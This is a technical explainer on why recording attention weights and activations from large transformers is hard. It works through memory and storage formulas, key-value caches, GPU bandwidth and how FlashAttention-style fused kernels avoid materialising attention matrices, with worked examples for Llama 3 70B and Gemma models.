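# Engineering constraints on extracting attention weights and activations from large transformers

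## What researchers record from a transformer

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current large language models. Given a text, it computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, producing many intermediate numbers along the way. Most are lost within a fraction of a second because the software reuses their memory once the next step is done. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain how a model arrives at its output, want to keep these intermediate numbers.

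Researchers record attention weights and activations from a transformer. Attention weights measure how much each word in the text draws on itself and on each earlier word. Activations are the vectors (lists of numbers) that the model computes for each word. A few lines of Python can save all of both for a small model and a short text. This is harder with large models because the fast code that runs them never stores the attention weights where other software can read them, the full set of weights grows with the square of the text's length, and the model is usually split across several processors.

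Attention weights are easy to confuse with the model's parameters, which people also call weights. Training fixes the parameters, but the model computes new attention weights for every text.

### A sentence on its way through the model

A program called a tokenizer first cuts a text such as "The cat sat" into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's tokenizer for its Llama 3 models averages 3.94 characters per token on a sample of English, so the three short, common words in this example probably get one token each.

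The model then looks up a vector for each token. In Llama 3 70B, which has 70 billion parameters, that vector has 8,192 numbers. Llama 3 70B is old, but it is a convenient example because its dimensions are public and newer models still follow its general layout.

This vector is the start of the token's residual stream, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes as the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers so far have added. Each layer has two parts, an attention part and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and each part reads the stream and adds its output to it. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, so by the end the vector for "sat" is the original one plus 160 additions. A last matrix turns that vector into one score per vocabulary entry, and the scores become probabilities for the next token (perhaps "on").

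### One attention head with small numbers

Attention moves information between tokens. Each layer's attention step has many heads that run in parallel (64 in Llama 3 70B). For every token, a head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, called the query, key and value. The head computes attention weights from the queries and keys, then uses those weights to mix the values.

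Each of these vectors has 128 numbers in Llama 3 70B, according to a table in *LIMINAL* (2025). *QiMeng-Attention* (2025) gives the same width for Llama 2 7B, Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 405B, although these models differ greatly in size. The invented head below uses vectors of four numbers.

| Token | Query | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| cat | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 2, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 1) |
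| sat | (0, 2, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) |

To compute how much "sat" attends to each token, the head takes the dot product of the query for "sat" with each key, multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products. The results are 0 for "The", 4 for "cat" and 2 for "sat". The head then divides each result by 2, the square root of the vector width, to get scores of 0, 2 and 1.

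A function called softmax turns scores into attention weights. It raises the number e to the power of each score (1, 7.39 and 2.72) and divides each result by their total, 11.11. The resulting weights are 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24, which sum to 1. The head then multiplies each of the three value vectors by its weight and adds the results, so "sat" receives (0.09, 0.67, 0.24, 0.91), most of it from "cat".

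For all tokens together, Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, write the operation as

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where the rows of Q, K and V are the tokens' queries, keys and values, and $d_k$ is the width of a key. A language model adds one restriction, the causal mask: no token may draw on a later one. The mask replaces the forbidden scores with minus infinity, which softmax turns into zero. For the three tokens the full attention matrix comes out as follows, each row holding the attention weights of one token.

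| | from The | from cat | from sat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **cat** | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0 |
| **sat** | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 |

A text of n tokens gives an n-by-n table. The table is called lower-triangular because every entry above the diagonal is zero. The other n(n+1)/2 entries, a little over half, can be nonzero.

Unlike the example, Llama-style models rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position before taking the dot product, so that word order affects the scores. Anyone who saves the queries and keys from before this step has to apply the rotation later to get the right attention weights.

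The head's result is only as wide as a value vector, so another learned matrix, the output matrix, maps it to the width of the residual stream, and the model adds it in. Elhage and colleagues show that each head can be treated as having its own slice of this matrix and making its own addition to the stream. Ordinary code instead stacks the results of all heads and multiplies them by the whole matrix at once, which gives the same sum faster. A normal run therefore never produces one head's contribution as a separate vector, and a researcher who wants it must compute it.

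### The MLP

The MLP then processes each token by itself. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) gives the form that Llama-style models use:

$$\text{MLP}(x)=W_{\text{down}}\left[\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)\odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\right]$$

Here x is the token's residual stream after a rescaling step. In Llama 3 70B, two matrices each expand x from 8,192 numbers to 28,672. SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero, and the circled dot multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The entries of this product are the MLP's neurons. The last matrix brings the product back to 8,192 numbers, which are added to the stream. Llama 3 70B has 3.5 times as many neurons in each MLP as numbers in the stream, and the 2026 models just cited have three times as many. Four times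 was typical when Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2021.

After that the next layer begins, with its own heads and its own parameters, on the updated stream.

### The usual recordings and their shapes

Researchers mostly save the same few quantities. TransformerLens is an open-source library for this kind of work, and its guide *TransformerBridge Model Structure* gives a name and shape for each place where a user can attach a hook. A hook is user code that runs when the model reaches that place and can read or change the numbers there. The table below follows the guide's list for one layer and one text of n tokens. When the library processes several texts at once, it adds a dimension to the front of most of these shapes.

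| Quantity | Shape | In Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | tokens × stream width | n × 8,192 |
| Queries | tokens × heads × head width | n × 64 × 128 |
| Keys (values are the same) | tokens × key heads × head width | n × 8 × 128 |
| Attention matrices | heads × tokens × tokens | 64 × n × n |
| Head results before the output matrix | tokens × heads × head width | n × 64 × 128 |
| Head results after the output matrix | tokens × heads × stream width | n × 64 × 8,192 |
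| MLP neurons | tokens × MLP width | n × 28,672 |

Only the attention matrices have n as two of their dimensions, so doubling the text length quadruples the number of attention weights but only doubles the number of activations. Among the activations, the head results after the output matrix, when stored separately for each head, take 64 times as much space as the residual stream they add up to.

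Attention weights show which tokens a head moves information from. Elhage and colleagues used them to identify induction heads, which locate an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it. They found these heads only in models with at least two attention layers. But attention weights don't show what information a head moves, which depends on the values and the output matrix.

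Activations carry the information a model processes. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to read a model's residual stream and reconstruct the outputs of its MLPs from a small set of active "features", many of which correspond to ideas a person can name. When they changed individual features, the model's output mostly changed as predicted. But in an 18-layer test model, replacing the MLPs with the features gave the same top next token on only about half of the test prompts. The method also needs attention weights, which it holds fixed at their recorded values while tracing how features influence each other. The resulting graphs therefore show what passed between two tokens but not why the attention head linked them.

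### Generating text: the key-value cache and shared keys

When generating text, a transformer first processes the whole prompt at once (prefill), then produces one token at a time (decode). Each new token draws on all the tokens before it. Because the causal mask prevents later tokens from changing the keys and values of earlier ones, the software computes these once and stores them in the key-value cache. The cache does not store queries, since no later step needs them, and it does not store attention weights either.

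Prefill produces the full triangular matrix of attention weights for every head at once. Each decode step then adds one row per head, one entry longer than the previous row.

The phases also strain the hardware differently. Prefill consists of large matrix multiplications, and the speed of arithmetic limits it. Decode does little arithmetic per step but has to read the parameters and the entire cache from memory for every token, so the speed of memory limits it. Li, Wang and Chen (2026), in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, work out the size of the cache as

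$$2 \times L \times H_{kv} \times D \times S \times b \ \text{ bytes}$$

for L layers, $H_{kv}$ key heads of width D, S tokens and b bytes per number. The 2 is there because the cache holds both keys and values. A model with the dimensions of Llama 3 70B needs 320 kibibytes per token at two bytes per number, or about 40 gibibytes for a prompt of 128K tokens. If it then writes another 32K tokens, decode reads roughly 1.5 petabytes from the cache in total. Any recording that happens during decode competes with this traffic.

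That figure would be eight times as large if every head had its own keys and values. Llama 3 70B has 64 query heads but only 8 key heads and 8 value heads, so eight query heads share each key head and value head. Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) introduced this arrangement, called grouped-query attention, in *GQA*. They averaged the key and value matrices within each group of heads in T5 XXL, an older Google model, then trained it for a further 5% of the original training steps. With separate keys for every head, the model took 1.51 seconds per sample and scored 47.2 on average over seven summarisation, translation and question-answering tasks. With 8 groups, it took 0.28 seconds and scored 47.1. With a single key head for all queries, it took 0.24 seconds, but the score fell to 46.6.

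Patel and Singh note that grouped-query attention has since become the default in the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. DeepSeek's models go further, caching one compressed vector per token and layer and computing the keys and values of all heads from it. Neither design reduces the number of attention matrices, because eight query heads that share a key still have different queries and so produce eight different sets of attention weights.

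### GPU memory, kernels and 16-bit numbers

Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have two kinds of memory that matter here. Main memory is large but comparatively slow, while on-chip memory, located beside the arithmetic units, is tiny and fast. For Nvidia's A100, a GPU from 2020, *FlashAttention-2* (2023) gives 40 to 80 gigabytes of main memory at 1.5 to 2 terabytes per second. It gives 192 kilobytes of on-chip memory in each of 108 processing units, or about 20 megabytes in total, at an estimated 19 terabytes per second. Patel and Singh list 80 gigabytes of main memory at 3.35 terabytes per second for the H100 of 2022, and 192 gigabytes at 8 terabytes per second for the newer B200.

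NVIDIA's *Programming Model* calls a program that runs on the GPU a kernel. A kernel loads its inputs from main memory, computes with them on the chip and writes its outputs back to main memory. Any values it does not write back are lost when it ends, so a hook can only record values that some kernel has written to main memory, or materialised. Fast attention code is a fused kernel, which performs several steps in a single run and keeps the intermediate results, including the attention matrix, on the chip.

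Researchers can keep recorded data in GPU main memory, where it leaves less room for the parameters and the cache, or move it to the host, the computer that controls the GPU. Host memory ranges from hundreds of gigabytes to terabytes, but the usual connection to it, PCIe, carries at most about 64 gigabytes per second on an H100-class machine, about a fiftieth of the speed of the GPU's main memory.

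The parameters of a large transformer often do not fit on one GPU. Those of Llama 3 70B take 140 gigabytes, more than an H100 holds. A common solution is tensor parallelism, which splits every layer across several GPUs. With eight GPUs, each would typically hold eight of the 64 query heads and the one key head they share, so no single GPU has all of a layer's queries or attention weights.

The 140 gigabytes assume two bytes, or 16 bits, per number. The two common 16-bit formats are half precision (FP16) and bfloat16. FP16 uses 10 bits for the fraction and 5 for the exponent, and its largest value is 65,504. Bfloat16 uses 7 bits for the fraction and 8 for the exponent, which extends the range to about 3.4 × 10³⁸ but leaves only two to three significant decimal digits. The weight that "sat" puts on "cat" in the example is 0.66524 to five places, which FP16 stores as 0.66504 and bfloat16 as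 0.66406. Errors of this size rarely matter for one number, but they can give two programs slightly different attention weights if the programs follow the same formula and round at different points. Newer GPUs also support 8-bit and 4-bit formats, which round more coarsely.

A researcher cannot keep every attention weight and activation from a large model processing a long text while the model runs at its normal speed on its normal software. The methods in use differ mainly in what the researcher gives up. Slower code can write everything out, while a sample or summary leaves out part of the record. A second calculation can produce the numbers afterwards, but the researcher cannot be certain they match those the deployed model computed. If somebody else hosts the model and runs the experiment, the researcher gives up control over the machine.

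## How much memory and storage a complete record takes

The size of a recording depends on the number of tokens in the text (n), the layers in the model (L), the heads in each layer (h), the width of the residual stream (d) and the bytes that each saved number takes (b). One layer's residual stream has n × d numbers. For the attention weights of one layer, *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) gives the formula

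$$M_{\text{attn}} = h \times n^2 \times b \ \text{ bytes}$$

Dividing the number of attention weights by the size of the residual stream gives h × n / d. In Llama-style models the widths of a layer's heads add up to the width of the stream, so d = h × d_head, and the ratio becomes

$$\frac{h\,n^2}{n\,d}=\frac{n}{d_{\text{head}}}$$

The attention matrices therefore take up more space than the residual stream once the text has more tokens than one head has dimensions. With the usual head width of 128, this happens at about 500 characters of English. If the researcher leaves out the zeros above the diagonal, the crossover rises to 255 tokens, the length of a long paragraph.

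The shortcut fails for models whose head widths do not add up to d. Google's Gemma 4 31B has a stream of 5,376 numbers and 32 query heads, according to *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once* (2026), but each head is 256 or 512 numbers wide. The longer form, h × n / d, still works and puts the crossover at 168 tokens.

### Llama 3.1 70B at three text lengths

Llama 3.1 70B has the same dimensions as Llama 3 70B, given earlier. According to *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026), it accepts texts of up to 128K (131,072) tokens, roughly the length of a novel. The table counts the residual stream once per layer, over all 80 layers, at two bytes per number. A gibibyte (GiB) is 2³⁰ bytes, about 7% more than a gigabyte, and a tebibyte (TiB) is 2⁴⁰ bytes, about 10% more than a terabyte.

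| Tokens | Residual stream | Attention matrices | Attention matrices without the zeros above the diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1.25 GiB | 10 GiB | 5 GiB |
| 8,192 | 10 GiB | 640 GiB | 320 GiB |
| 131,072 | 160 GiB | 160 TiB | 80 TiB |

The last column assumes the software stores only the lower triangle, packed into a shorter array. An ordinary square array also stores the zeros above the diagonal, so it takes the full amount of space.

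A complete record also includes the queries, keys, values, head results before the output matrix, and MLP neurons. With these added, the total is 6.75 times the size of the residual stream alone, or a little over 1 TiB at full length. The attention matrices become larger than this whole set at 864 tokens.

Keeping the heads' results separate after the output matrix takes h × n × d numbers per layer. That is more than the attention matrices take for texts shorter than d tokens (8,192 in this model), which includes most everyday texts. At 1,024 tokens, these results need 80 GiB. But there is little reason to store them, because anyone with the model's parameters and the smaller head results from before the output matrix can compute them later.

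A complete record of attention weights is large even for a small model. At 131,072 tokens, each head's matrix takes 32 GiB regardless of model size, so a smaller model saves space only by having fewer heads. Based on the layer and head counts in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the record takes 32 TiB for the 8B model and 504 TiB for the 405B model. The 8B model's parameters take about 16 gigabytes, so its attention record for a single text of this length is about 2,000 times larger than the model.

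### GPU memory: room for one layer

Code can copy each layer's matrices off the GPU and reuse the space for the next layer, so the GPU doesn't have to hold all 80 layers' matrices at once. The minimum is then the size of one layer's matrices, which is 2 TiB (2.2 terabytes) at full length. Code that keeps the scores while it computes the attention weights from them needs twice that.

One layer's attention matrices would fill the memory of 28 H100s, not counting the model itself. With nothing else in memory, a single H100 could hold one layer's matrices for a text of 25,000 tokens.

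Newer hardware raises this limit but does not remove it. NVIDIA lists the GPU memory of its Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs, as 288 gigabytes per GPU and 20.7 terabytes in total. The whole rack can hold the matrices of nine layers. Eight of the GPUs have almost enough memory for one layer. Each would need 275 gigabytes for eight heads' matrices and 17.5 gigabytes for an eighth of the parameters, a total of 292.5 gigabytes, which is 4.5 more than it has.

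Researchers can get below this limit by processing one head at a time, which needs 32 GiB. Softmax is computed separately for each row, so they can also process only some of the rows of each matrix at a time. Both methods lower peak memory but don't change the total amount of data.

### Storage: the total for one text and for many

At full length, the attention matrices for one text take 160 TiB (176 terabytes), or 88 terabytes without their zeros. The Vera Rubin rack has up to about 75 terabytes of memory, including 54 terabytes of CPU memory and the rest GPU memory. Even without their zeros, the matrices don't fit, so a researcher who wants all of them has to write to disk during the run.

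For a collection of texts, storage per token is a more useful measure. Every token adds 1.25 MiB (mebibytes) of residual stream, however long the text is. The attention matrices add 10 MiB per token in texts of 1,024 tokens and 1.25 GiB per token in texts of 131,072. Splitting long texts into short pieces therefore makes the attention record much smaller, but it also removes the connections between distant tokens, which may be the reason for studying long texts.

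Storing queries and keys instead, and computing the attention weights from them later, would take 180 GiB at full length.

### Transfer time to the host

The data also has to leave the GPU over the PCIe link, which on the H100 carries 64 gigabytes per second in each direction (NVIDIA, 2022). NVIDIA's specification sheet lists 128 gigabytes per second, the total for both directions, but a recording only uses the outbound direction.

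At the one-way speed, the full-length residual stream takes 2.7 seconds to reach the host, and the attention matrices take 46 minutes. If eight GPUs share the model and each has its own link at full speed, the attention matrices take just under six minutes.

Whether that slows the run depends on how long the GPUs spend computing, since they can compute and copy at the same time. PyTorch's *Graph-based CPU Offloading for TorchTitan Frontier Model Training* (2026) describes software that moves activations to the host during training and brings them back for reuse. On models that use all their parameters for every token, the software freed 10% of peak GPU memory while slowing training by less than 1%. Freeing 33% on Llama 3 8B slowed training by 20%, because the GPU's computation no longer lasted long enough to cover the copying.

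By a rough estimate, processing 131,072 tokens with Llama 3.1 70B takes about 4 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations, a little over half of them in attention. Eight H100s working at half their peak speed would finish in about ten seconds. Even one link can copy the residual stream to the host in that time, while the GPUs compute. Copying the attention matrices would take minutes even over eight links, so the GPUs would spend most of the run waiting.

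Real transfers can be slower than the link allows. PyTorch's engineers measured about 350 gigabytes per second when the host memory was attached to the same processor as the GPU, and about 120 when the data had to cross to another processor. Both speeds exceed what one PCIe link of the H100's generation can carry, so they probably describe a faster connection or several links combined, but they show that the location of the host memory can change transfer speed about threefold. Preparing the host memory also takes time. Reserving a separate buffer for each of 155 tensors added roughly 465 milliseconds to every training step, and reusing the buffers did the most to reduce the overhead from about 50% to about 22%.

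On the newest machines, CPU memory is now a tighter limit than the link between CPUs and GPUs. NVIDIA lists a combined bandwidth of 65 terabytes per second between the CPUs and GPUs of a Vera Rubin rack, enough to move 160 TiB in a few seconds if the load is spread evenly. The CPU memory would fill before a third of that data had arrived.

### Models with sliding windows

All the totals so far assume that every token can draw on all earlier ones in every layer. Many recent models restrict this. In a sliding-window layer, also called a local layer, each token can draw only on the last w tokens, so a row of the attention matrix has at most w nonzero entries. Layers without this restriction are global. The total for a model that mixes the two is approximately

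$$b \times h \times \left(L_{\text{global}}\,n^2 + L_{\text{local}}\,n\,w\right)$$

The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model family with five local layers for every global one and a local attention window of 1,024 tokens. Google's developers wanted to shrink the key-value cache, since local layers don't need to keep tokens that have left the window, but the design also makes the attention record smaller. They found that the ratio of local to global layers had little effect on how well the model predicted text, even at seven to one.

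Gemma 4 31B has the same ratio, with 50 local and 10 global layers. If all 60 were global, its attention matrices at 131,072 tokens would take 60 TiB. Because the local layers use windows, the matrices take 10.4 TiB, of which 10 TiB is for the global layers. Leaving out the zeros above the diagonal reduces the total to 5.4 TiB.

Code that writes a full n-by-n table for each local layer, with zeros outside the window, still produces 60 TiB unless the researcher crops the tables. Local layers also don't reduce peak GPU memory, because a single global layer still needs 1 TiB.

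Some models go further and replace most of their attention layers. Moonshot's Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, has 69 linear-attention layers and 24 layers that use a compressed form of ordinary attention, according to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026). A linear-attention layer keeps a running state of fixed size and updates it with each token, so it has no softmax and no n-by-n matrix to record. Each update overwrites the previous state, so a researcher who wants the history has to copy the state at every step. The resulting record is a series of activations, not a table of which token drew on which.

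### Checking a published estimate

*Stream* (Rosser, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) uses the size of the attention record to argue for a method that keeps only the strongest blocks of each attention matrix. It gives the size of one matrix for 100,000 tokens as 20 gigabytes, which is correct at two bytes per number. It gives the total for Gemma 3 4B as 3.84 terabytes, but the model has 34 layers of 8 heads, and 272 matrices of that size would take 5.44 terabytes.

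Both totals also treat every layer as global, but Gemma 3 4B has only five global layers, as *AnchorKV* (2026) notes when calculating the model's cache size. The matrices for the global layers take 800 gigabytes. The 29 local layers add about 48 gigabytes if the researcher keeps only the entries inside the windows, for a total of 0.85 terabytes, or about 0.45 terabytes without the zeros above the diagonal.

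The published figure is therefore too low for code that writes out every full table and more than four times too high for code that crops the tables. Rosser and colleagues' argument still holds, because even 0.45 terabytes is far more than fits on the consumer GPUs they have in mind. The model's residual stream for the same text takes 17 gigabytes.

### What large activation collections took in practice

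The largest recordings researchers have described contain only activations. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) recorded activations from Google's Gemma 2 models to train sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rebuild each activation from a small number of learned directions. In every layer of the 2B and 9B models, they recorded the attention head outputs before the output matrix, the MLP output and the residual stream after the MLP. They trained most of the autoencoders on activations from 4 or 8 billion tokens.

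Lieberum and colleagues used 32-bit numbers, which take four bytes each. The 9B model's stream has 3,584 numbers per token, so for 8 billion tokens the formula gives 8 billion × 3,584 × 4 bytes, or 104 TiB, for one place in one layer. They report about 100 TiB. For all three places in all layers of both models, they report about 17 PiB (pebibytes, each 1,024 TiB), and the formula gives about 18 PiB if all three places are as wide as the stream. Some longer training runs, a few layers of the 27B model and a reserve of extra tokens brought the total to about 20 PiB.

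They calculated that storing the activations for 10 to 100 days typically cost at most a tenth as much as running the model again to regenerate them once. They expected regeneration to be the better choice if disk space was short, if the disks were too slow or if they had known all their training settings in advance. Training one autoencoder on the 9B model without delays required reading more than 1 GiB per second from disk. At 1 GiB per second, reading the 160 TiB of attention matrices for one long text would take 45 hours.

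Storage probably loses its cost advantage over recomputation for attention weights in long texts. At 131,072 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B produces 1,024 times as many bytes of attention weights as of residual stream, while attention only about doubles the arithmetic of the run. A tenfold advantage would disappear at a much shorter length.

The successor project recorded the larger Gemma 3 family. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports about 110 petabytes of stored data, roughly five times as much as the first project. In the technical paper of the same name, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe recording at the same three places in every layer of five models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They also trained transcoders, networks that imitate an MLP and so need both its input and its output.

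McDougall and colleagues do not give a token count. Assuming 8 billion tokens and 32-bit numbers, as in most of the earlier project, the formula gives 62 petabytes for the three places and 83 with the MLP inputs. About 10.6 billion tokens would account for the full 110 petabytes, so the total is plausible, though the formula can't confirm it exactly.

Recordings of one place in one layer take far less storage, even for very large models. The interpretability company Goodfire needed about 33 terabytes, after compression, to store such recordings from the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2 Thinking for 3 billion tokens. The full attention matrices of Llama 3.1 70B would fill 110 petabytes of disk after only about 625 texts of maximum length, or 82 million tokens.

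## How fused attention kernels avoid storing attention weights

Unfused attention runs the three steps of the attention formula (query-key products, softmax, weighted sum of values) as separate kernels and passes the results through GPU main memory. A fused kernel does all three steps for one small piece of the attention matrix at a time, then overwrites that piece. The output is the same apart from rounding. Engineers designed these kernels for speed and low memory use, and not storing the attention weights is a side effect.

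### Why unfused attention is slow

*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu et al., 2022) describes how unfused attention uses memory. One kernel computes the scores and writes them to main memory. A second reads the scores, applies softmax and writes out the attention weights. A third reads the weights and multiplies them by the values. An n-by-n table therefore moves to or from main memory four times, and a separate step for the causal mask adds more transfers.

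For Llama 3.1 70B and a text of 131,072 tokens, each crossing moves 160 TiB, so four crossings move 640 TiB. Eight H100s would need about 26 seconds just to move this data, compared with the roughly ten seconds estimated earlier for all the arithmetic in the run.

Memory bandwidth slows softmax the most because softmax does only a few operations per byte it moves. ICLR Blogposts' *The Evolution of FlashAttention* calculates that a step on an A100 needs about 12.5 operations per byte to keep the arithmetic units fully used. Outside matrix multiplication, this GPU can do 19.5 trillion 32-bit operations per second and move 1.555 terabytes per second.

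### Softmax one block at a time

A kernel could avoid this traffic by finishing with each piece of the matrix while that piece is still on the chip. But softmax divides by a sum over the whole row, so no attention weight in a row is final until the kernel has processed every score in that row.

The row's largest score causes a similar problem. Software normally subtracts it from every score before taking exponentials to prevent overflow, since the exponential of any score above about 11 is too large for FP16. The subtraction doesn't change the attention weights, because it scales every exponential and their sum by the same factor.

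*Online normalizer calculation for softmax* (Milakov and Gimelshein, 2018) showed how to find the maximum and the sum that softmax needs in a single pass over the scores. The standard method read the scores once for the maximum, again for the sum and a third time for the final values. The online method combines the first two passes by keeping a running maximum and a running sum, and it multiplies the old sum by a correction factor whenever the maximum rises. Milakov and Gimelshein proved by induction that this gives the same result as the standard method. They developed it for the softmax that produces a model's word probabilities, not for attention.

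On a V100 GPU, the method made softmax up to 1.3 times faster for long rows. Milakov and Gimelshein suggested that merging softmax with the step before it would save more but expected this to be harder. FlashAttention merges softmax with the steps before and after it.

To do so, it also keeps a running output. Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention-4*, give the update rules. For one row, with scores $s_k$ and values $v_k$ in block j, they are

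$$m_j=\max\left(m_{j-1},\ \max_{k\in j}s_k\right)$$

$$\ell_j=e^{m_{j-1}-m_j}\,\ell_{j-1}+\sum_{k\in j}e^{s_k-m_j}$$

$$o_j=e^{m_{j-1}-m_j}\,o_{j-1}+\sum_{k\in j}e^{s_k-m_j}\,v_k$$

Here m is the running maximum, which starts at minus infinity, and ℓ and o are the running sum and running output, which both start at zero. After the last block, the kernel divides o by ℓ to get the head's result for that token.

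### A row of four scores

Suppose a row has scores 1, 3, 2 and 5, split into blocks of two. To keep the arithmetic short, the values are the single numbers 10, 20, 30 and 40.

In the first block the maximum is 3. The exponentials are e⁻² = 0.135 and e⁰ = 1, so the running sum is 1.135. The running output is 0.135 × 10 + 1 × 20 = 21.353.

In the second block the maximum rises to 5, so the kernel multiplies the old sum and the old output by e³⁻⁵ = 0.135. They shrink to 0.154 and 2.890. The new exponentials are e⁻³ = 0.050 and e⁰ = 1, and adding them and their values gives the last column of the table. (The calculation uses more digits than the text shows.)

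| | Start | After scores 1 and 3 | After scores 2 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running maximum m | −∞ | 3 | 5 |
| Running sum ℓ | 0 | 1.135 | 1.203 |
| Running output o | 0 | 21.353 | 44.383 |

The head's result is 44.383 / 1.203, or 36.88. The kernel also computes the logsumexp, the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated scores, as

$$L=m+\ln \ell = 5+0.185=5.185$$

Code that has the whole row at once gets the same numbers. It subtracts 5 from all four scores, and the exponentials 0.018, 0.135, 0.050 and 1 add up to 1.203. Multiplying each exponential by its value and adding the results gives 44.383. The two methods agree because e^(s−3) × e^(3−5) = e^(s−5), so the correction factor converts exponentials that used the old maximum into ones that use the new maximum.

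### From one row to a whole head

The kernel processes many rows together. It divides a head's queries, keys and values into blocks small enough for on-chip memory. Multiplying a block of queries by a block of keys produces a rectangular piece of the score matrix, called a tile. In *FlashAttention-2*, the work for one block of queries goes as follows:

1. Load the queries and set m, ℓ and o to their starting values for every row.
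2. Load the next block of keys and values.
3. Compute the tile of scores and apply the causal mask if the tile touches the diagonal.
4. Update m, ℓ and o for every row, then reuse the tile's space.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no keys remain.
6. Divide o by ℓ, and write the output and one logsumexp per row to main memory.

The 2022 version reversed this loop order, holding a block of keys and values on the chip while it went through the queries. It therefore had to write unfinished outputs to main memory and load them again for the next block of keys and values. FlashAttention-2's order keeps the unfinished output on the chip. FlashAttention-2 also skips every tile that lies entirely above the diagonal, about half of the tiles in a long text, which makes causal attention 1.7 to 1.8 times faster than attention without a mask.

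Dao and colleagues size the tiles so that blocks of queries, keys, values and outputs fit together in on-chip memory. On an A100 with a head width of 128 and two-byte numbers, their rule gives tiles of about 128 queries by 192 keys. One head's attention matrix for 131,072 tokens would then have about 700,000 tiles.

Dao and colleagues introduced FlashAttention in 2022 and compared it with earlier work by Rabe and Staats, which also computed attention in blocks to avoid storing the full matrix. Rabe and Staats wanted to reduce peak memory, and their code ran at about the speed of unfused attention or slightly slower. FlashAttention was two to four times faster than unfused attention because it reduced the number of memory reads and writes.

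### What is left after the kernel ends

For each token and head, the kernel writes only an output vector and one number, the logsumexp, to main memory. For Llama 3.1 70B at full context length, the logsumexps of all heads in all layers take 2.5 GiB at four bytes each, a tiny fraction of what the attention matrices would take.

The kernel saves the logsumexp for the backward pass, which follows each run during training. The backward pass computes gradients, which measure how much a small change in each number would change the model's error. The gradients for queries, keys and values depend on the attention weights, so unfused code keeps each layer's attention matrices until the backward pass reaches that layer.

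FlashAttention recomputes the attention weights in the backward pass instead of storing them. The backward kernel loads blocks of queries and keys, recomputes each tile of scores, subtracts each row's logsumexp and takes the exponential. This gives the final attention weights because the logsumexp already covers the whole row. The kernel uses the tile to compute gradients and then overwrites it.

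The gradient of softmax also involves a sum over the whole row. If P is an attention weight and dP the gradient with respect to it, the gradient with respect to a score is

$$dS_{ij}=P_{ij}\,(dP_{ij}-D_i),\qquad D_i=\sum_k P_{ik}\,dP_{ik}$$

Dao and colleagues show that $D_i$ equals the dot product of the output vector for token i and the gradient with respect to that vector. Both vectors have only as many entries as the head dimension, so the backward kernel never has to hold a full row of attention weights.

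A fused backward pass returns gradients for queries, keys and values, but it holds dP, the gradient with respect to the attention weights, only in on-chip memory. Researchers who use gradients to estimate which parts of a model affected its answer therefore can't read gradients for individual attention weights.

### How much memory traffic the kernel saves

Dao and colleagues compare the two methods by counting how many numbers move between main memory and the chip. For n tokens, head width d and on-chip memory that holds M numbers, they prove that one head needs

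$$\Theta(nd+n^2)\ \text{ (unfused)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \Theta\left(\frac{n^2d^2}{M}\right)\ \text{ (FlashAttention)}$$

The symbol Θ means "proportional to, for large inputs", so these expressions leave out constant factors. The result holds when M is between d and nd.

The unfused expression comes from reading the inputs, which have nd numbers, and moving the matrix, which has n². FlashAttention's expression comes from looping over the keys and values. These have about nd numbers in total, and the chip holds about M at a time, so the 2022 version needs about nd/M rounds. Each round goes through all the queries and outputs, another nd numbers, so the total is n²d²/M.

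For long texts, FlashAttention therefore moves about d²/M times as much data as unfused attention. With 192 kilobytes of on-chip memory and two-byte numbers, M is about 98,000, so the factor is about 1/24 for heads of width 64 and 1/6 for heads of width 128. If M were smaller than d², FlashAttention would move more data than unfused attention. If M were as large as nd, all the keys and values would fit on the chip, and the traffic would be proportional to nd, the size of the inputs.

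*Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) points out that memory traffic still grows with the square of the text length. The arithmetic does too, but the memory the kernel needs grows only in proportion to the length.

Dao and colleagues also prove that no exact method can do better by a growing factor across the entire range of M. ICLR Blogposts makes the stronger claim that the lower bound holds at each value of M, but the 2022 paper leaves bounds of that kind to future work.

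Measurements on an A100 also show large savings. The test used the dimensions of GPT-2 medium (16 heads of width 64) and a batch of 64 texts of 1,024 tokens each. Unfused attention moved 40.3 gigabytes in a forward and backward pass and took 41.7 milliseconds. FlashAttention moved 4.4 gigabytes and took 7.3 milliseconds, although it did 13% more arithmetic because it computed the attention weights twice.

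Most of this advantage applies to prefill. In decode, reading the key-value cache accounts for most of the memory traffic. In Llama 3 70B, each group of eight query heads reads 256 cached numbers per earlier token. Moving the heads' scores and attention weights to and from main memory would add only 32 more, or about 12%.

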